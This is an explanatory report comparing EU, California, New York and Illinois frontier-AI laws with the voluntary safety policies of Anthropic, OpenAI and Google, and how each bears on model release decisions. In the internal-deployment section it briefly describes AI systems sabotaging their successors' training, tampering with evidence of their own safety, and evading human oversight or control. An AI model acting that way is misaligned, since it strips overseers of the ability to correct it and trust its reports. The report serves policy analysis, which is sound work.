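# How compliance frameworks and internal safety policies shape frontier AI release decisions

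## Release decisions and the documents that bear on them

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to let people outside the company use a model and, if so, when, who can use it, in which countries and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering for misuse, limiting who has access and protecting the model against theft. The decisions with the highest stakes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

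Two kinds of document bear on release decisions. Developers write internal safety policies on severe risks voluntarily, and they publish or file compliance frameworks to meet a law. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has both. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and other regulation. The two overlap a good deal because the compliance framework grew out of practices the company already followed. They can still differ, because Anthropic keeps the voluntary policy for what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

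A release decision often also determines who can use a system and under what safeguards. When Naver, a South Korean developer, identifies a risk in a system, its policy allows it to limit access to authorised users or delay release until further safeguards are ready. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that apply to everyone else, so two customers can have the same model under different safeguards. Legal responsibility can also differ by region. In its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, ChatGPT developer OpenAI makes one corporate entity responsible for the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for the European rules.

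### External release and internal deployment

External release means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it, whether to every customer or to a limited group. Internal deployment means using the model inside that company. A company can deploy a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

How much this distinction matters depends on the danger. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk that a criminal will use it to plan an attack, though the model could still be stolen or misused by staff. Internal use may be the more dangerous setting if the worry is that the model itself will behave in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems to arise mostly within major AI companies, because a system in heavy use there could influence how its successors are trained and tamper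 with the evidence about its own safety.

The documents cover internal deployment less fully than external release. OpenAI applies its compliance framework to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports give the company's view of the dangers from its models. They cover every publicly deployed model, but cover an internal model only if it could pose risks of sabotage or of automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. Under SB 53, as Anthropic summarised the bill when it endorsed it, developers publish their risk assessments for powerful new models before deployment, but give the state confidential summaries for internally deployed models. The public may therefore learn less about a model's risks if its developer decides not to release it.

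### From dangerous capability to published report

Both kinds of document rest on much the same reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the commitments as if-then commitments, in which the developer puts certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

Biological weapons are the easiest case to follow. The developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from what an AI model can do to a catastrophe. For example, a person with basic scientific training might make a known pathogen because the model fills the gaps in their knowledge. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI places one threshold at the point where a model gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological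 or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold is called "High" in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework and "Tier 2" in its compliance framework, with nearly identical wording.

The developer then has to determine whether the model has reached the threshold. This is difficult because evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous abilities, measure only proxies for those abilities. OpenAI acknowledges that a low score on some of its evaluations helps to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. It also treats the abilities that testers elicit on one occasion as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. The final determination is a judgement on all the evidence. In practice, developers have often applied the safeguards when in doubt. OpenAI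 has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers took heightened precautions in 2025 on similar grounds.

Some safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and close monitoring of accounts, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any filter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve company policies public in December 2025 and found deployment safeguards in all twelve and protection of the weights in eleven.

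No safeguard works perfectly, so after testing the model's abilities without counting on any safeguards, the developer assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the harm and adds a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. This seems to be the weakest point in the procedure, because two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the documents would not resolve their disagreement.

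Anthropic's policy also includes an argument from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. A company can argue that its own model adds little risk and release it even when the total risk from the industry is high. Anthropic has committed to acknowledge openly when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk.

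If a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy it unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The developer also publishes its reasoning behind a release decision, usually in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards.

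### How companies came to have two documents

The voluntary policies came first. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. That version tied capability levels to required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar protocols, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

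Lawmakers then adopted the format. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in 2025. Providers can sign the code to show that they meet the Act, and the code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. In California, Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July 2025 that he was amending SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). He drew on a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

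The working group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves the design of risk management to them and requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes the law as favoring transparency and disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. As a result, a large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework, and SB 53 then obliges it to comply with that framework.

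Companies responded by separating their compliance documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic published the change openly, together with its reasoning, but it had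 already designated the compliance framework, not this policy, as its document under SB 53. By July 2026 the voluntary policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year.

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, a document that serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

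New York and Illinois, like California, have enacted frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

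California has since begun to move beyond disclosure. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November he presented proposals for legislation that would go much further, though they do not bind anyone yet. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state instead of by the companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power for the state to order a model shut down in an emergency.

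### What the two documents leave open

A frontier model nearing release may now fall under both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy. OpenAI describes its two frameworks as together setting out its practices, which is a fair description while they agree but little help in determining which one governs the release decision if they conflict.

Compliance frameworks and voluntary safety policies define severe risks differently. OpenAI's compliance framework counts the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a systemic risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents. If one document calls for more caution than another, a company can satisfy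 both by following the stricter one. The two would conflict only if one required something the other prohibited.

The hardest question is whether either document changes what companies do. Researchers who study organisations call a gap between formal policy and what staff do "decoupling". Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect risk management. They also found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, and cited a study showing that companies had fulfilled some measures in earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others.

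In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses from its first year under its policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days after the policy's three-month interval had ended. The company said the delay had produced better tests, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version. That may well have been sensible, since rushed testing can miss what a model is able to do, but it also means that Anthropic restored compliance by changing the policy. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a document has shaped a company's conduct. Better evidence would be a case in which a company delayed, restricted or withheld a model to its own disadvantage, and would not have done so without the document.

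## What the laws require before a model is released

European and American law contain both duties to stop a release and duties to disclose test findings, but duties to disclose are far more common. If a developer found that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a duty to stop would forbid release until the developer had reduced the risk, while a duty to disclose would allow release the same day, as long as the developer published or filed what it had found.

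A duty to disclose can still slow a launch, because a company that must publish a report with its model has to write it first. But if the report is accurate, its contents can't block the launch. A duty to follow rules the company wrote for itself is harder to classify. It can stop a release only if those rules would. The American state laws depend heavily on duties of this kind.

### The European Union

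The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI providers on those whose models carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the European market, and can spread at scale. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

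A model falls under these duties by default once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that chapter of the Code of Practice, the experts who chaired its drafting doubted that the 10^25 threshold would last. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it.

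Article 55 of the Act has applied since August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its four main duties: providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None explicitly bans release, but a provider that found a serious risk and launched without addressing it would presumably break the duty to mitigate. The duties do not specify how much risk may remain or when a provider must hold a model back.

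The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further, setting out a sequence of steps for providers that sign it, beginning with a written safety framework. In the framework, the provider describes its capability thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers, and the safeguards each tier requires. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, names who is responsible for managing the risks, and discloses whether governments or other outside parties have a say in its decisions.

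The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office should therefore have about a week to read a new provider's framework before launch, but nothing in the chapter requires the provider to wait for the office's approval.

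Next, the provider must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. Every signatory has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It adds any other systemic risks it identifies and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. It then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing meant to uncover unexpected abilities, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, so the code does little to reduce the vagueness about acceptable risk that Bengio and colleagues found in company frameworks.

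The code requires providers to use independent external evaluators for this testing in addition to their own staff, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A provider can go without external evaluators if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that has already met the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The fourth commitment is the one that can stop a release. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories promise to go ahead with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If a provider finds that the risks are unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning before proceeding. It may also have to keep the model off the market, restrict access to it or withdraw it. The promise covers development and use as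 well as sale, so it can bind a company that has no plans to release the model.

The provider decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the code limits that choice. For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the provider does not run out of thresholds as its models improve. The provider must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and users may get round the safeguards. A provider could still choose lenient criteria, but it would have to defend them in writing to a regulator.

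Safeguards must suit how the provider plans to release the model and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. One of the code's examples is staged access, in which vetted users get the model first and others follow if monitoring finds no problems. A finding of unacceptable risk may therefore lead to a narrower release instead of none. The provider must also protect the model against theft, unless anyone can already download the weights of a more capable model.

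Finally, the provider must give the AI Office a model report. The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples let the AI Office see how the model behaved as well as how it scored.

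The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version covers the reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape, but the full test results can arrive about three weeks after launch, when many people may already be using the model. The European system therefore relies on the provider to decide whether to withhold a model, and the regulator can use the report to judge that decision afterwards.

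Some of these duties apply again when a model changes. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the model's safety argument, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The provider must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

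### Signing the code, or refusing to

When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the duty to withhold a model with unacceptable risks but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any part.

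A provider that has not signed the code must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of doing so. According to CSET, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Signing does not give them immunity, and Samwald and colleagues state among the code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

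Meta has therefore made no promise under the code to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The Act still requires it to mitigate systemic risk, and a regulator would probably judge its efforts against what the signatories do. The difference may be small when any competent assessment would show a serious danger. It would matter more in a doubtful case, because a signatory has committed in advance to criteria and a safety margin, while Meta could argue afterward about what the Act requires.

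### California

SB 53 distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers, and places most of its duties on the second group. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model, so later work on a model can bring a company over the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

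The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, and its definition is much more specific than Europe's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with such a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

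- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or acts with the same independence in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some dangers that the European code includes. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs a model step by step seems to fall outside it, because a human is supervising. The definition does not mention large-scale manipulation of public opinion. It also does not cover harms that build up over many small incidents, such as thousands of separate frauds, even if the total passes $1 billion.

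The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. This condition limits developers' use of the argument that a model adds little to existing risk. A developer can rely on the exclusion if a textbook already contains what its model tells users, but not if the only other source is a competitor's model.

The central requirement is that large developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework covering ten matters. The framework must describe how the developer draws on recognised standards, sets and tests capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses third parties to assess risks, and reviews the assessment results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights,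 the response to safety incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Although this list resembles the European one, the law does not require the framework to prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A company must describe how it reviews test results before deployment, but it could apparently meet that requirement by stating that senior managers read the results and use their judgement. Some of the company policies that METR compared had no rule for halting deployment.

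If a company does write such a rule, it becomes legally binding because SB 53 requires the company to "comply with" its own framework. For example, if a framework states that the company will not deploy a model above a certain biological threshold until its safeguards have passed an outside test, deploying the model without the test would break California law. SB 53 can therefore stop a release, but only on terms the developer has set. This also gives the developer a reason to keep those terms vague, to avoid the legal risk of a firm promise.

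The developer can also change its framework. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a copy of this part of the law as codified, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material modification. The text does not settle whether a company may act on the new version before publishing it. If a company removes a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the change on 30 March, it has met the deadline, but its public framework still contained the threshold when the model came out. California could reasonably argue that the company still had to follow the published version, and the company could answer that the law gives it 30 days.

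When deploying a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains this information is enough, so companies that already published system cards could continue much as before.

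The requirement to publish this report is a simple disclosure duty. The developer can publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public has no guaranteed time to read it before the model is available. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies what it has removed as far as those concerns allow. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

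SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so a preview for a few business customers counts. The definition excludes giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly to evaluate it, so developers can get independent tests done before they have to publish anything.

Large developers give California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are not tied to a release date, and no result in them obliges a developer to stop using a model, so they serve to inform officials.

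California's legislators knew SB 53 was a mild law. An Assembly committee analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its preamble says only that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, and its operative sections impose no general duty to take that care.

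### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

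The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the whole original article with one that does not prohibit releasing a model because of the risk it poses. New York thus dropped the prohibition before it had ever applied to a release. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the new text as taken from California's law, although several provisions of the original remain. Together with the veto in California, the repeal suggests that governors were willing to accept published frameworks but not a general legal test of whether a model is safe enough.

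The new version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, as well as the same computation and revenue thresholds, ten framework subjects and transparency report. Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish. A small difference in wording could matter, because a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" them. A framework made up of general principles would be easier to challenge in New York.

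The one express prohibition in the New York law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. On paper, this can stop a release. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and nothing about what the model can do, so a developer could meet the requirement even if its model were exceptionally dangerous.

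New York's regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks directly, which could make disclosure considerably more demanding over time. However, the examples in the act all concern information, so they are hard to read as permission to create a licensing system for models.

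Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The definitions and most of the duties are materially the same in all three states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit of whether a company has complied with the law. Companies do not have to wait for the audit before releasing a model.

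The Illinois duties take effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, much as in New York. The duty to write and follow a framework begins a year later. Lawyers disagree about when the transparency report duty begins. American Legal Blogger dates it from 2028, but the version of the bill that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no separate date for it, which would put it in 2027. The earlier date would fit oddly for large developers, because the report is supposed to summarize assessments made under a framework that they don't have to write until 2028.

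In practice the gap may not matter much, because a large developer should already have a framework for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have become a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. That seems right for disclosure, where one well-prepared set of documents can serve all three states with small adjustments. But calling the laws a national safety standard would be misleading, because two companies could comply fully in all three states while applying very different tests to their models.

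There is no federal counterpart that requires review. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review process for new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes it as voluntary.

### One model under five sets of rules

Whether the developer in the pathogen example may release its model can depend heavily on the jurisdiction. Suppose it adds filters that block most dangerous requests but that a determined user can sometimes bypass. A signatory of the European code must compare the remaining risk with its own criteria, including the safety margin. If the risk is too high, it cannot offer the model generally in the EU, though it might offer it to vetted biologists. In California, the answer depends on what the developer committed to in its framework. If the framework makes release conditional on filters that pass a certain test, and these filters fail,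 a launch would be unlawful. If the company committed only to weighing the risks and benefits, it can launch the model and publish a summary of the danger on the same day.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty before or at release | Can it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A model with systemic risk, by default above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model | Indirectly. Launching with a serious unmitigated risk could break the Act, but there is no explicit bar |
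| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (signatories only) | Placing such a model on the EU market; also developing or using it | Confirm a framework two weeks ahead, find the risks acceptable, apply safeguards, give the AI Office a model report | Yes, if the provider finds the risks unacceptable under its own criteria. The framework and report are disclosure |
| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Follow the published framework and publish a transparency report | Only if the company's framework sets a condition that the model does not meet |
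| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on file | As in California; also if the company has no current statement on file, whatever the model's risk |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028) | Same thresholds, in Illinois | Disclosure statement on file from 2027; framework from 2028; transparency report at deployment | In 2027, only if the company has no current statement on file; from 2028, also as in California |

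## How developers divide compliance documents from internal safety policies

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but an existing voluntary policy could qualify with some additions. Most companies already had much of the material. METR compared twelve voluntary policies and found that all of them had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and nine had provisions on how often to run evaluations.

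A company could therefore expand its existing safety policy, or leave it unchanged and write a separate document for regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document, while Google appears to have expanded its existing policy.

### Anthropic

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said it covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and AI sabotage or loss of control. The framework sorts a model's abilities into tiers for these risks. It also describes the company's safeguards and how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

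Anthropic (2026) has since added harmful manipulation to the list in the July update of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments. The addition probably reflects Anthropic's European duties, since the European code covers manipulation and SB 53 does not.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is deliberately narrower because Anthropic wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Anthropic writes in the introduction that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements, but it is not designed to be comprehensive". Where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy, the company will address them "through separate documents". Anthropic included the same statement in version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite.

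A footnote applies this division to the two meanings of "catastrophic risk", which differ greatly in scale. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would be far smaller than the existential threats and global destabilisation Anthropic gives as examples. A model that made such an attack more likely might therefore fall under only the compliance framework.

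The voluntary policy also covers different risks. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

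Another threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use their position for sabotage. The last concerns automated research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The fear is that such rapid progress would upset the balance of power between states. That harm would be hard to express as a single incident with a number of deaths, and Anthropic doesn't list automated research by name among the risks in its compliance framework.

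Conversely, the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation. The omission of cyberattacks is the most striking, because Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic does assess cyber risks, but only the compliance framework specifies what level of hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy is the better-known document.

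The voluntary policy is also less closely tied to individual launches. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. SB 53 requires a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote one compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for both California and Europe. It published the document nearly five months after California's SB 53 took effect, so it presumably relied on its older Preparedness Framework in the meantime. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

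OpenAI limits its compliance framework to models that meet a legal definition, either California's for frontier models or Europe's for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, does not depend on the computation thresholds in those laws. A small model specialised in biology could therefore fall outside the compliance framework but still come under the Preparedness Framework.

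The compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the European code requires developers to address. Some of the wording comes from California law. OpenAI's description of loss of control, for example, closely follows SB 53's clause on autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

OpenAI reproduces California's measure of harm less exactly, counting more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but omitting the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. The omission probably has little practical effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that its systemic risks include catastrophic risks as California defines them.

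For three of the four risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives help that attackers could get from public sources, or assists them with known methods. A Tier 2 model substantially helps small organisations attack on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

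The tiers cover some of the listed risks better than others. Above the lowest level, the CBRN tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

The European code requires measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, but the public summary of OpenAI's European framework has none for harmful manipulation. The full version may contain more. OpenAI argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring after launch may suit this risk better than testing beforehand, since influence campaigns depend on how people use a model.

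In a short news item, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, Marchetti (2026) reports that, according to critics, OpenAI had earlier dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI now documents for regulators a risk that it removed from its own policy. A legal document can therefore be broader than a voluntary one, even though companies usually present their voluntary policies as going beyond the law.

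OpenAI has not fully separated its compliance framework from its Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment.

### Google and the other large developers

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance framework. It is reasonable to infer that version 3.1 also serves as Google's framework under SB 53, but the main evidence is the apparent lack of a separate one.

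Some of the changes in version 3.1 support that inference. The document now refers to "Google" instead of its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, perhaps because legal duties fall on the company. Google also reorganised its risk management into five steps that end with a "risk acceptance determination", a term close to the European code's wording. According to the GovAI post, the clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

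The framework covers misuse of models for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also has a combined category for AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). A single document therefore covers both manipulation, which Anthropic addresses in its compliance framework, and automated research, which Anthropic addresses in its voluntary policy.

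Google also made the framework more demanding. Its existing thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover severe harm. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which require an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a model could cause significant but less severe harm. Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding defences against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. A company that only wanted to limit its legal exposure would have had reason to omit these additions.

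However, some of the new text is vague. For CBRN weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't define the boundary between them. The GovAI post also criticises the new governance section, which mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures without identifying who can block a deployment. The vagueness could come from legal caution or from uncertainty about how to measure the risks.

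| Document | Purpose | Models covered | Risks | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other regulation | Anthropic's frontier models | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | Tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Public models, and internal ones with significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Four thresholds |
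| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53, and public summary of the European framework | Models within the legal definitions, mainly those released externally | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers, except for manipulation |
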